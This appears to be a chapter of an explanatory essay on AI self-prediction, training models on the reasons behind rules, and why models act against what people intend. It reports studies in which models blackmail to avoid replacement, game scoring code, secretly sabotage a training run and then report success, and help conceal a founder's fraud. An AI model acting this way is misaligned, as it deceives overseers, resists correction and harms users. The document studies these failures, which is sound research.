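The critics' claim depends on whether a model can anticipate its behaviour in situations unlike those in its training. Binder and colleagues used new test sets, but the models had already practised predicting the same features of their behaviour. The researchers found no consistent improvement on tasks further from the training, such as answering questions about a model's own circumstances or coordinating with copies of itself.

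*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) covers situations closer to those that matter in practice. Blandfort and Pawar measured how often 12 models, some of them the same system with and without added reasoning, did things such as abandon a correct answer, lie under pressure, exploit a scoring rule or break a company's policy. Each of the nine evaluations covered many situations. They then compared several ways of predicting in which situations a model would do these things most. The table gives the average correlation between the predicted and measured rates.

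| Who predicts, and from what | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, from its own record in other situations | 0.19 |
| A separate model, from the same record | 0.28 |
| The model, from the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about "capable AI agents in general", from the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, from the exact questions | 0.35 |
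| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The models' self-descriptions showed some knowledge of how AI assistants behave but very little of how each model differs from the others. Newer and larger models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, did not describe themselves more accurately. Models also described themselves too favourably, giving rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

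There may be little self-knowledge to find where all models behave alike. The models behaved very differently on the tests of whether an agent breaks a company's policy, and there, asking a model about itself predicted its behaviour better than asking it about agents in general, by about 0.2 in each of two tests. But other models' answers about themselves predicted that model's behaviour about as well, so even this gain may not come from self-knowledge.

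These situations were new to the predictions, though many may resemble the models' training data. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests self-prediction in new situations more directly. The researchers trained two small models to judge claims about their own behaviour, using prompts from one collection of conversations, then tested them on prompts from a different source. Both models improved substantially on the new prompts, so trained self-prediction can transfer. An outsider with the same training did equally well, which suggests that the models had learned patterns in their behaviour that anyone could learn. Training also had limits in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), where models learned to report internal signals while researchers altered those signals. Their reports improved on out-of-distribution data, but they could not report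 on neurons or layers left out of the training.

A system doesn't need privileged access to its own workings to reflect. Smith's canoeist, for example, could have learned what he did wrong from a friend's film of the accident. But the source of a system's account of itself matters when its goal has misgeneralised. Suppose the CoinRun agent could talk, and someone asked which way it would run if the coin were on the left. If it answered from a general theory of agents trained on this game, it would say that it would run left, towards the coin, and its mistake would stay hidden. If it simulated itself, it would find that it would run right, and could notice that this conflicts with what its designers wanted. The evidence that models simulate themselves covers only short answers, and the self-descriptions that Blandfort and Pawar collected look more like the product of a general theory.

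Models have reported weights and tendencies that no text had described to them, so the critics are wrong that a trained model cannot represent its own behaviour. But developers cannot rely on a model's predictions of what it would do in a new situation, because none of these experiments tested whether a model known to have learned the wrong goal can predict its behaviour where that goal conflicts with the intended one.

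## Whether teaching the reasons for rules helps in new situations

A model that cannot predict what it will do in a new situation might still act well there if it has learned the purpose of its rules. Suppose a restaurant bans dogs from its kitchen, and a customer walks in with a cat. The rule doesn't cover cats, but a cook who knows that it is meant to keep hair out of the food will stop the cat too. If the critics are right that a fitted function cannot use the purpose of a rule, teaching a language model that purpose should make no difference in situations the rule doesn't cover.

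Developers write their rules, and often the reasons for them, in a document called a model specification or constitution. Several studies from 2026 compare models that learned rules or examples of good behaviour with models that also learned the reasons.

### A test of behaviour in an unfamiliar role

The main test in these studies measures agentic misalignment. Anthropic first published results from it in 2025. A model acts as an email agent for a fictional company, reading and answering messages by itself. The messages show that the company may replace the model, and that the model could prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. In one version, the model's stated goal is to serve American interests, and an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it. The emails reveal that Kyle is having an affair, which the model could threaten to expose.

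*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) explains how this differs from the simple conversations in which models often learn good behaviour. The model has to use tools and work through a lot of material. Nobody points out the opportunity to do harm, so the model has to find it. If it refuses to do harm, it must accept its own replacement.

Models from several companies sometimes did serious harm in such tests. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes the reasoning of a model that chose blackmail, which called the plan an "ethical gray area" but put its goal first. The model had read the emails correctly and found a workable plan, so its mistake, like the second courier's, was not a loss of competence.

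Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic attribute the blackmail mainly to a gap in the training of the Claude 4 models. Almost all the safety training consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. In a situation this training didn't cover, the model seems to have fallen back on its pretraining, the first stage, in which it learns to predict a huge body of text. It treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story might do.

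The researchers also considered whether later training had accidentally encouraged the behaviour. They doubt it did, partly because misalignment fell during reinforcement learning in their experiments. This evidence is limited because the experiments used only tasks meant to make the model harmless.

### Examples with and without reasons

An earlier method, described in *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024), taught models the text of safety specifications and trained them to recall and reason about it before answering. According to OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), the models use their chain of thought, the reasoning text they write before an answer, to find the relevant part of the company's policies. In an older method called Constitutional AI, a model critiques and revises its answers during training but doesn't learn to do so when it answers users. OpenAI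 used deliberative alignment for its o-series models and reported very precise adherence to its policies. But adherence to a policy doesn't show how a model behaves where no policy applies.

Kutasov and colleagues first tried training Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of good behaviour. They generated scenarios similar to the test, in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way of achieving it, and fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 responses that avoided the unethical option. Across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime), the average rate of misaligned behaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent.

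The researchers next generated responses with an extra instruction, for example to acknowledge uncertainty, avoid deception and leave final decisions to people. They removed the instruction before training, so the model trained only on the responses. The AI in these examples still refused to do harm, but it more often explained its refusal in terms of ethics and values. The best version of this training lowered the rate to about 3 per cent.

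In another dataset, a user rather than an AI faces the dilemma and asks for advice. In one conversation, a security architect for a power grid wants automatic defences to affect more of the network without human approval, because attackers are exploiting the delay this approval causes. Claude declines to name a threshold, asks why an earlier automatic response cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests acting automatically only where the effects are small and easy to reverse.

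| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusals in scenarios like the test | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Refusals with ethical reasoning | 29 million tokens | about 3% |
| More refusals with ethical reasoning | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| The same advice without its final rewriting | – | 19% |

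The advice contained no examples of an AI protecting itself or refusing to do so, so practice on similar scenarios cannot explain its effect. The model trained on it also did best in a broader assessment of misaligned behaviour. Training on scenarios like the test can make a model look safer than it is. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such scenarios, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods.

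The advice was related to the test in subject but differed in form. To produce it, the researchers gave a model a summary of the behaviour that worried them, an AI taking extreme action to advance its own interests. They then asked the model for relevant principles from Anthropic's constitution.

In the last step of making the advice data, Claude compared each response with the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote it to fit better. Without this step, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 19 per cent, almost as high as with no extra training. Leaving out an earlier step, in which Claude rewrote the users' questions, raised the rate only to 2 per cent, an increase within the margin of error. The content of the responses therefore matters a great deal. But rewriting them could have made the advice sounder and the assistant's character more consistent, as well as the reasons clearer,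 so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reasons.

Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why their methods work. They ran most of the experiments on small and medium-sized Claude models, and they don't claim the methods would prevent reward hacking in training that encourages it. Opus 4.5 scored zero on the agentic misalignment tests, but they say it might still do harm in scenarios they haven't tested.

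### The same examples with different reasons

If models can use reasons, stating a reason should settle questions that examples alone leave open. Li and colleagues tested this with preferences about cheese.

1. They wrote two specifications with the same preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One explained these by a liking for affordable things, and the other by a liking for American things.
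2. They took two copies of Llama 3.1 8B that had only been through pretraining and trained each on synthetic documents discussing one of the specifications. They call this stage model spec midtraining because it comes between pretraining and fine-tuning.
3. They fine-tuned both copies on exactly the same chats, which expressed the cheese preferences.
4. They asked each copy about subjects that were not in the chats.

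The copy trained on the affordability documents preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The other copy gave more pro-American answers to economic and cultural questions. Both copies had the same chats, so the chats cannot have caused the difference. The chats fitted two explanations equally well, as did the coin levels and the choices in the Deep Value Benchmark, and the documents gave the model a reason to favour one.

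The documents had a weaker effect without the cheese chats, so the models had connected the examples with the stated reason and applied that reason to new subjects, rather than just repeating opinions from the documents. However, the specifications spelled out the general values, so the models didn't have to infer why someone might prefer cream cheese.

Li and colleagues, who were at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, then tried the method on agentic misalignment in two open Qwen models. They wrote a specification about self-preservation and protecting one's goals. It explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that good ends justify harmful means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They trained the models first on documents about this specification, then on short conversations that followed it.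 The table shows how often the models took misaligned actions in the test.

| Model | Starting rate | Deliberative alignment baseline | Documents and conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The baseline used the same kind of conversations, with written reasoning but without the documents. It followed only the part of deliberative alignment in which a model learns from examples, so the comparison does not test OpenAI's full method. The documents also helped when the conversations contained no written reasoning. On both models, the documents combined with these conversations did better than the baseline.

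How much the documents help depends on how many example conversations a model receives. Li and colleagues varied the number from 1,250 to 80,000 and kept the documents the same. Qwen2.5 needed about a fortieth as many conversations to reach a similar result when it also had the documents. But Qwen3 did about as well without the documents when it had plenty of conversations that included written reasoning, and its rate of misaligned behaviour came close to zero either way. Enough examples with reasoning may teach a model much of what the documents do, although a harder test might still reveal a difference.

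The email agent's situation was new to the models, but the specification already covered the motive that the test provokes. The test also cannot distinguish a model that uses the reasons from one that has become more reluctant to harm people, because both would leave Kyle alone. A case where a rule and its purpose call for different actions could distinguish them. For instance, a cook who understands why the restaurant bans dogs would let a customer bring in a china dog. The cheese experiment comes closer to such a test because the two reasons led to different choices, but nothing important depended on those choices.

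### Explained rules and longer lists of rules

A developer can try to make a specification cover more situations by explaining its rules or adding more of them. Explanations might help a model decide what to do when no rule covers a case. More detailed rules would leave fewer such cases, and values may be too vague to constrain a model in an unfamiliar situation. Li and colleagues link the disagreement over these approaches to differences between OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, and note that developers have mostly settled such questions by philosophical argument.

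The study compared three specifications with the same five core rules. The first stated the rules without explanation, the second added the values and motives behind each rule, and the third divided each rule into many narrower ones. The second and third were equally long, and the models received the same amount of training on each specification.

Both additions reduced agentic misalignment compared with the bare rules. Explanations had a clearer advantage in reducing policy misuse, Li and colleagues' term for a model reinterpreting its own safety rules to justify a harmful action. For example, a model might interpret a rule about protecting the public as requiring it to prevent its own replacement. With the bare rules, the rate of policy misuse was 20 per cent in Qwen2.5 and 6 per cent in Qwen3. Explanations cut these rates to 2 per cent and zero, while the longer list cut them to 12 and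 2 per cent.

A plausible interpretation is that stating a rule's purpose limits how a model can read the rule. A model could use "protect the public" to justify almost anything if it can decide what the words cover, but a reading that defeats the stated purpose is harder to defend. Others can check these results more easily than those on Claude, because Li and colleagues used open models and released their code.

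### Principles that arrive with the question

A rule's purpose can also be explained in a model's prompt, without changing the model's parameters. Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reflect*, developed a procedure in which a model checks its own answers against written principles.

1. The model reads the principles and the user's question, then drafts an answer.
2. It rates the draft from 1 to 5 on each principle.
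3. If any rating is below 3, it writes a critique and revises the draft.

In their example, a user asks where to buy a gun to protect a family. The draft answer describes legal sellers and background checks. The model gives the draft a 2 for how well it considers different cultural perspectives, and the revised answer adds that communities disagree about gun ownership.

This procedure contains a simple version of all four parts of reflection. The model has a draft of its own behaviour to examine, the principles set out what the answer should achieve, the rating compares the draft with the principles, and the revision changes the result. But the researchers arranged the steps, and the principles mostly describe what an answer should be like without explaining why.

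Bell and colleagues tested models on principles they had not been fine-tuned to follow, such as including a historical parallel from a non-Western context, and used GPT-4.1 to judge the answers. When the models checked and revised their first drafts against a set of 12 principles, violations fell from 7.7 to 3.5 per cent for GPT-4.1 mini, from 47.3 to 13.3 per cent for Claude Haiku 3.5, and from 4.0 to 2.9 per cent for a small Mistral model. The prompt for the first drafts already included the same principles, so the gain came from checking and revising.

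Bell and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on the revised answers. Its average score rose from 1.68 to 4.60 out of 5, even when the prompt didn't include the principles. But fine-tuned models could do worse than an ordinary model when they went through the full Reflect procedure. They suggest that the models had learned to imitate how a good answer looks, for instance by naming principles. The rating step may then have missed answers that didn't follow the principles. If so, this is the kind of superficial fit critics expect from training on examples.

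A later study, *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), trained the checking process itself. Each training question came with 8 to 15 principles, drawn at random from a pool of 125, so the models could not succeed by learning one fixed set. The models first learned the format from examples written largely by GPT-4.1. Reinforcement learning then rewarded revisions that a judge model preferred to the draft, and penalised drafts that were worse than those of the original model.

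The researchers tested five open models with principles that were not in the training data. The table shows how often a judge, Claude Opus 4.8, preferred the trained model's answer, from the lowest-scoring model to the highest.

| New principles | Against the original model with the principles in its prompt | Against the original model using Reflect |
|---|---|---|
| General | 82.5–94.7% | 66.8–86.9% |
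| Medical | 63.0–90.5% | 59.9–86.3% |
| Financial | 51.5–82.4% | 57.2–80.2% |

The general principles came from the same collections as the training principles, and some were as simple as being friendly, so medicine and finance are a better test of unfamiliar situations. The gains there were smaller but mostly clear, except for Mistral's 51.5 per cent in finance, which could be chance. To check the judge, the researchers also asked 162 people to compare answers. A majority of them chose the trained model's answer in 85.3 per cent of comparisons, and the judge chose it in 91.3 per cent.

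Some of the improvement came from revising more often. The trained models revised more than 90 per cent of their drafts. When the researchers counted only cases where both the trained model and the Reflect procedure revised, the win rates for two of the five models fell to 55 and 59 per cent, which could be due to chance. For the other three, they stayed between 65 and 83 per cent. The trained models' final answers were about twice as long, but the win rates were similar when the trained model gave the shorter answer.

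The study is good evidence that models can learn to apply principles they receive only at run time. But the models wrote answers and took no actions, so the study doesn't show how they would treat a principle that conflicted with a goal. Bell and colleagues also cannot rule out that the written critique differs from the process that produced the final answer.

### How training on one value affects others

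The wording of a value gives little indication of what else will change when a developer trains a model on it. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained four open models from the Olmo and Qwen families on one value at a time and measured how this affected their behaviour on other values. The study used 66 values from Anthropic's constitution.

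Suppose a model follows some other value at a rate a before the training and a′ after it, where 1 means always. The effect is

(a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the rate rises, and (a′ − a) / a if it falls.

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 scores 0.5 because it closes half the remaining gap to 1, while a fall from 0.6 to 0.3 scores −0.5 because it loses half the original value.

Liu and colleagues then tried to predict these effects from the similarity between values. Similarity in wording barely predicted them (correlation 0.05). They did better by comparing the model's activations for answers supporting each value with its activations for answers opposing it. Values with similar patterns tended to affect each other (correlation 0.45). The highest correlation possible for this type of measure was about 0.89.

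In another experiment, the researchers trained models on 64 different sets of six values, then inserted into their conversations a reply that broke one of the values. Models were better at returning to their values when the six values had similar activation patterns, with a correlation of 0.43. Similarity in wording again predicted little.

These findings are compatible with the cheese experiment. Liu and colleagues' models learned from examples of a value in use, without documents explaining it, so the study doesn't measure what explanations add. It does show that people who write a specification cannot tell from the text alone how training on it will affect a model's other behavior. For instance, training on empathy made models more likely to promote conspiracy theories in earlier research that Liu and colleagues cite.

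### Character, coverage and prominence

Some of the improvement in Anthropic's experiments may come from a change in the character a model is playing. When Kutasov and colleagues gave the AI in a sabotage scenario a name other than Claude, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often. The reasons against sabotage are the same whatever the AI is called, so changing the name would not affect a model that relied only on those reasons.

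Fictional stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, although they were not specifically about blackmail. In models that started from pretraining, stories and documents about the constitution lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. The stories often explained why a character acted as it did, so they taught reasons and character together. The researchers are unsure whether other stories about kind and ethical AIs would have worked as well.

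Making the training data more varied had a separate effect. Kutasov and colleagues took training chats that contained harmful requests, made the background instructions more varied, and added descriptions of tools. The model then improved somewhat faster on the agentic misalignment tests, even though the tools were never useful and the users' requests stayed the same. The tool descriptions made the training look more like the tests without giving the model any new reason to behave well.

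OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, compared three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini. One copy trained on 230,000 documents in which AIs behave well, another on the same number in which they behave badly, and the third on neither. Both sets of documents also gave the AIs' reasons for their choices. All three copies then learned to reason on tasks such as mathematics and coding, with no safety training.

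On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the copy with the good examples did best and the copy with the bad examples did worst. In more varied conversations, these two copies mostly did about equally well, and both did at least as well as the third. When the copies acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. The researchers suggest that the documents helped in conversations by making AI safety more prominent in the model, whether the AIs in them behaved well or badly.

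Prominence cannot explain the cheese result, because both specifications covered the same preferences and only the reasons differed. The other disagreements with Li and colleagues are smaller than they look. Li and colleagues found that documents worked well only alongside examples of aligned behaviour, and OpenAI's models had no such examples after their documents. In OpenAI's blackmail test, which took place in a conversation, the copy with the good documents behaved better than the copy with the bad ones. The documents may matter mainly because they influence what a model learns from later examples.

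A model can also improve broadly without such documents. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained an OpenAI model with rewards for traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. It did better on 44 of 53 other benchmarks than a model given the same amount of ordinary training. In another experiment, they rewarded these traits only in conversations about health, and the model still improved on tests of deception and reward hacking outside health. Training on similar situations is unlikely to explain that improvement. The researchers interpret their results in terms of personas, or characters, that training can strengthen. But the training also rewarded models for explaining their thinking, so learning to give reasons may have contributed.

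The explanations overlap because a specification both gives reasons and describes a character. A model could learn both as facts about Claude without adopting Claude's values. Kutasov and colleagues found that models with better recall of the constitution also tended to blackmail less, so the training did more than teach them to recite it. But the models described their own beliefs differently when asked "what do you think" than when asked "what does Claude think". The difference remained after further training on high-quality responses, and the researchers found it even in Opus 4.5.

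## When a system knows what was intended and acts otherwise

A technician who earns a bonus for every repair ticket she closes may start closing tickets without repairing anything. She already knows what the bonus is for, so explaining it to her again would change nothing. Similarly, a machine might represent the intended goal accurately while something else determines what it does.

The critics' claim doesn't cover a system that correctly relates its instructions to what people value and then disregards the result, because such a system would fail for a different reason from the one they give. Writers on AI argued about whether such a system is possible long before language models existed to test. The argument began with a proposal about human happiness.

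### Smiles as a measure of happiness

In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building machines that love people. He distrusted rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, because rules are ambiguous and a very intelligent machine might search them for loopholes. Instead, engineers would train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build what those machines had learned permanently into more intelligent ones, so that human happiness reinforced the behaviour that led to it. Hibbard warned against reducing people's happiness to one number, such as an average, because that might reward a machine for causing the deaths of unhappy people.

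Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the plan would fail even without that mistake. In a mailing-list message that Hibbard (2003) quotes, he wrote that a euphoric drug or vast numbers of microscopic mannequins could satisfy such a machine's goal. The machine would seem to work well until it had the power to replace people with mannequins. In a later version of the objection, the machine fills the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces.

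Hibbard (2006) replied by email that anyone who could build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser that was more accurate than a person and would not mistake a molecular picture for a human face. He added that Yudkowsky was criticising an old version of his idea. In 2004, Hibbard had proposed that the machine keep learning to recognise people and their happiness, guided by those people's agreement.

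Hibbard was probably right about what the machine would know. But a machine built to his 2001 plan can classify faces using either its general knowledge, which improves as it learns, or the built-in recogniser, which controls its reward. Suppose the recogniser scores a smiling person 0.97 and a molecular picture 0.99. The machine may know that the picture is not a person and that nobody wants it, but plans that produce such pictures still earn more reward. A perfect recogniser would remove this error, but as Yudkowsky pointed out, the machine would then make as many real smiling faces as it could, which people don't want either.

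Hibbard's *Reply to AIRisk* describes reinforcement learning as separating a machine's motives from its means of achieving them. This separation makes the problem possible, because a machine that learns more about the world can improve its means without changing its motives. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he still rejected the smiley-face objection but admitted a different mistake, because a machine rewarded for people's satisfaction would change people to make them easier to satisfy.

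### Loosemore's argument from fallibility

It seems odd that a machine could be clever enough to take over the galaxy and still treat a drawing as a happy person. The AI researcher Richard Loosemore develops this into an argument in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*. His main example is a machine that decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip after its programmers tell it to maximise human pleasure.

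1. A superintelligent machine would know that its own reasoning can go wrong. Its concepts are imprecise, its probabilities contain errors, and it sometimes has to stop a search early.
2. When the programmers object to the drip, their objection is strong evidence of a mistake.
3. If the machine goes ahead anyway, it is acting as though its conclusions could not be wrong, which contradicts what it knows about itself.
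4. A machine that tolerated such a contradiction would have made similar mistakes throughout its development, so it could never have become superintelligent.

Whether this works depends on the machine's goal, as one commenter on the essay pointed out. B001 is the quantity the machine is coded to maximise, and B002 is what people actually mean by benevolence. Suppose the machine is 90 per cent sure that the drip serves its goal. If the goal is B002, and the programmers would object to 95 per cent of plans that don't serve B002 and 5 per cent of plans that do, their objection lowers the odds that the drip serves it from 9:1 to 9:19, a probability of 32 per cent. If the goal is B001, and B001 is the amount of dopamine in people's brains, the programmers would be just as likely to object whether or not the drip raised it. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the machine remains 90 per cent sure.

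Loosemore's argument therefore succeeds when the machine is mistaken about facts that matter to its goal, or when its goal refers to what people want. A machine pursuing B002 that ignored the objection would be handling evidence badly, and would probably do so elsewhere. The argument fails for B001. The machine can accept that it is fallible, that its programmers made an error and that they never wanted the drip, because none of this affects how much dopamine the drip will produce. It is not contradicting itself, and ignoring irrelevant evidence would not have stopped it from becoming intelligent.

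Loosemore replied to the commenter that his essay had already refuted this standard view. Another commenter suggested that a machine with a drive to seek the truth would come to care about actual benevolence. But such a machine could satisfy that drive by learning what benevolence is without caring about it, much as a historian can learn what a medieval guild wanted without wanting it too.

Loosemore also makes a stronger, practical proposal. Programmers could add code that intervenes whenever the machine's plan seems to conflict with what they say they intended. Yudkowsky liked the idea but worried that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore asks why it would not consult them first. He is right that nothing forces engineers to rank efficiency above the check, and a check that runs before every action would also run before the machine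 rewired anyone's brain. But the engineers still have to define consent. A machine that only needs to obtain a "yes" could describe its plan in flattering terms or ask when the programmers are tired.

Rob Bensinger, another writer on AI risk, had already answered an earlier version of Loosemore's argument. He imagined a genie that understands a wish better than the person who makes it. Its intelligence gives it an accurate picture of what that person values, but doesn't make it share those values. Programmers can't solve this by telling a machine to become benevolent once it is clever enough to know what that means, because they first have to make it value following that instruction. Bensinger grants that a machine that valued its programmers' real intentions would improve itself to serve them better, but he thinks that giving it this motive is most of the problem. Loosemore considers it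 an elementary step in the machine's design.

Both arguments were mainly about machines whose goals programmers write by hand. Loosemore blamed the danger on a rigid, logical design and expected better of systems in which many small parts settle on an answer by satisfying large numbers of weak constraints. He counted about seven billion people as human-level examples of the second design and found none of the first. Language models are much closer to the design he preferred. They also acquire both their knowledge of people and their tendencies to act through training, so one might hope that their actions would reflect that knowledge.

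### Cheating that the model disowns

AI systems sometimes act against what they know their users want. METR, an organisation that tests how well AI agents work on their own, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models from several developers had tried to get impossibly high scores on its tasks by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting the task set-up. For example, an agent that has to make a program run faster might tamper with the timer. When METR asked the models about such strategies, they disavowed them and showed that they knew users would not want them. METR had tried the tasks on people and AI agents beforehand to make sure that the instructions were clear, so misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation.

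The answers are good evidence that the models had the relevant knowledge, but weaker evidence that they were using it when they cheated. In the experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, a model broke its lines at the right width, but the width became available to report only after someone asked about it. Knowledge of a user's wishes might likewise have no influence until somebody mentions them. Researchers could test this by asking the model about those wishes before it acts, or by looking for a pattern inside the network that represents them as it works. If a model wrote that the user would object to tampering with the timer, and tampered with it in the next step, we could rule out the possibility that the knowledge was inactive.

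METR concludes that the models seem misaligned with the user's goals. Their behaviour is consistent with a general aim of scoring well, since cheating raised the score and did nothing for the user. But it is also consistent with a collection of habits that had raised scores in training, without any general aim. The difference would matter in a new situation, where a model that aims to score well could invent a way of cheating that it had never practised.

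### Sabotage and fraud in simulated companies

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes agents whose motives seem to have little to do with scores. The researchers put models from six companies into simulated workplaces and searched for serious failures. An AI auditor ran each simulation, and people read the transcripts.

In one simulation, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro works on a research project that is about to train a model in a way that weakens the model's internal representations of introspection. Gemini objects that the training would take away the model's ability to withdraw consent, but the project's leader overrules it and restricts where it can post. Gemini notes in its written reasoning that the team would notice if it cancelled the training and would probably start again. It therefore secretly alters the run so that the training has no real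 effect, then reports that everything went well. It admits what it did only after the leader asks pointed questions about the run.

Gemini evidently knew what the team wanted, because its plan to hide the change depended on that. Its reasoning and actions both suggest that it acted out of concern for the model. Lynch and colleagues treat written reasoning with caution, since it may not reflect the process that produced the behaviour. Alternatively, Gemini may have been playing a part in what it took to be a test. In 12 of 20 runs, it mentioned that the situation might be an evaluation. It secretly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, so this suspicion made little visible difference, though a moderate effect could easily go unnoticed in so few runs.

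Across the 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered secretly in 11 and openly in 8. Of the other eleven models, only Kimi K2.6 acted secretly, in one of its 20 runs. Nine of the eleven interfered without permission in 5 to 13 runs but told the team. Lynch and colleagues adapted the scenario to some of the models during their search, so the figures are evidence that the behaviour recurs but not a fair ranking of the models.

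This case is difficult for the critics. Gemini represented its instructions, compared them with something it treated as valuable, and changed its behaviour as a result. That comes close to meeting the four requirements of reflection, but the comparison led it to deceive the people it worked for.

In another simulation, GPT-5.5 is working on the laptop of Marcus, a founder who is closing his company. The model sends 11 investors a notice with a figure that the company's lawyer has not approved. It drafts a reply to one of them that leaves out a $35,000 payment to Marcus, and then removes the payment from the company's records. It refuses only when Marcus asks it to rewrite the minutes of a board meeting.

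GPT-5.5 never wrote that it was helping to conceal fraud, although it had read the documents that pointed to this. In a similar run, it refused to send the notice because the figure would mislead investors. In another, it sent the notice, found stronger evidence, and warned the investors even though Marcus had told it to stop. The model could therefore recognise the fraud, but we can't tell whether it did in the first run. Lynch and colleagues distinguish a model that misses a harm from one that sees it and proceeds, because the two need different safeguards. A prompt to stop and think might help the first model notice the harm, but the second has already noticed it.

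Marcus also complicates the idea of an intended goal, because GPT-5.5 failed by doing what its user intended. A system that acts for one person has to weigh that person's wishes against those of other people, including its developers, and it can know what each of them wants without knowing whose wishes should prevail.

### What training may have rewarded

Some philosophers hold that nobody can sincerely judge an action to be wrong without being at least somewhat inclined to avoid it. If the same is true of machines, a model that says cheating is wrong but still cheats must either be inclined to avoid cheating but more strongly inclined to cheat, or not actually be judging cheating to be wrong.

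If the model has competing inclinations, training may have strengthened the wrong one. Suppose a program earns 1 point in training if it passes a set of tests. The model can write a working program 40 per cent of the time, so honest work earns 0.4 points on average. Tampering with the tests succeeds 90 per cent of the time unless the developers notice. If they notice a share c of the tampering and take off a point whenever they do, tampering earns on average

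0.9(1 − c) − c = 0.9 − 1.9c

This is more than 0.4 unless the developers catch over 26 per cent of it. On a harder task, where honest work succeeds only 5 per cent of the time, they would have to catch about 45 per cent. The incentive is therefore strongest on tasks where the model is least able to do what people want.

This process doesn't remove the model's knowledge of what users want. That knowledge may help it cheat, since a model that can predict what developers would object to is less likely to get caught. Separate training in ordinary conversations rewards the model for saying that cheating is wrong. The model can keep both habits if few training examples bring them into conflict.

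This diagnosis implies that better training could fix the problem. Developers could make scorers harder to fool, reward honest reports of failure, and train models on tasks where their words and actions have to match. Lynch and colleagues note that Anthropic has greatly reduced misaligned behaviour in the original blackmail tests, and training on the reasons for good behaviour seems to have contributed. But the new cases show that progress on known tests does not prevent failures on others.

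The diagnosis works well for the reward hacking METR found, but less well for Gemini's sabotage, which earned no obvious score. To explain the sabotage, we would have to assume that training had made Gemini's concern for AI systems stronger than its honesty towards colleagues. That may be true, but it is an after-the-fact explanation, and the behaviour would have been hard to predict from it.

### Reckoning and judgement

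The other diagnosis, from 3-Lisp designer Brian Cantwell Smith, is that the model isn't making a judgement at all. His 2019 book distinguishes reckoning from judgement. Reckoning is calculation with representations, which computers excel at. In *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, Melanie Mitchell quotes his definition of judgement as deliberation "grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action" and suited to its situation. In *Reckoning and Judgment*, a summary of his thesis for a 2019 talk, Smith predicts that reckoning systems will change the world but says that nothing in AI as then conceived comes close to judgement.

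Smith's argument starts from the richness of the world. *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (Keer, 2022) recounts his example of a group of islands. How many there are depends on whether each small outcrop of rock counts, and nothing in the sea itself settles that. People have to divide the world into objects in ways that suit their purposes, which Smith calls registering it. Any such division can leave out something important. A thinker must therefore be able to tell a thing from a description of it and give the thing priority when the two conflict, which Smith calls deference to the world.

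Computers often cannot knowingly act against what someone intended. Suppose someone tells a computer to copy a file to the memory stick in its slot, and someone else swaps the stick just before the copying starts. The computer copies the file to the wrong stick. It has only the description "the stick in the slot", which the new stick satisfies, so it cannot detect the mistake.

Smith adds that a system must care about the difference as well as be able to tell it. It must see itself as something that knows about the world and can be wrong. According to Elliott Hauser's review of the book, Smith follows the philosopher John Haugeland, who complained that computers "don't give a damn". Without that commitment, a system can manipulate accurate representations and still have no reason of its own to care whether they are true.

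Smith's argument offers an explanation of reward hacking. Working programs normally pass their tests, but a program can also pass without working. A programmer committed to making the program work would regard a faked pass as worthless. A reckoning system has no such commitment, so it can produce either a working program or a faked pass, whichever is easier. If it then says that users would not want a faked pass, it resembles the drunk in Smith's example who talks about the evils of drink.

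Keer finds it hard to tell which parts of Smith's account describe a specific mechanism and which are only placeholders for a future theory. Smith's "judgement" also includes wisdom and even virtue, so showing that machines lack it does not show which missing part causes a particular failure. Hauser points out that people were racist and sexist long before algorithms existed, and would have liked Smith to discuss people who lack judgement. If judgement is an ideal that people often fall short of, a machine's failure to reach it doesn't show that the machine differs in kind from people.

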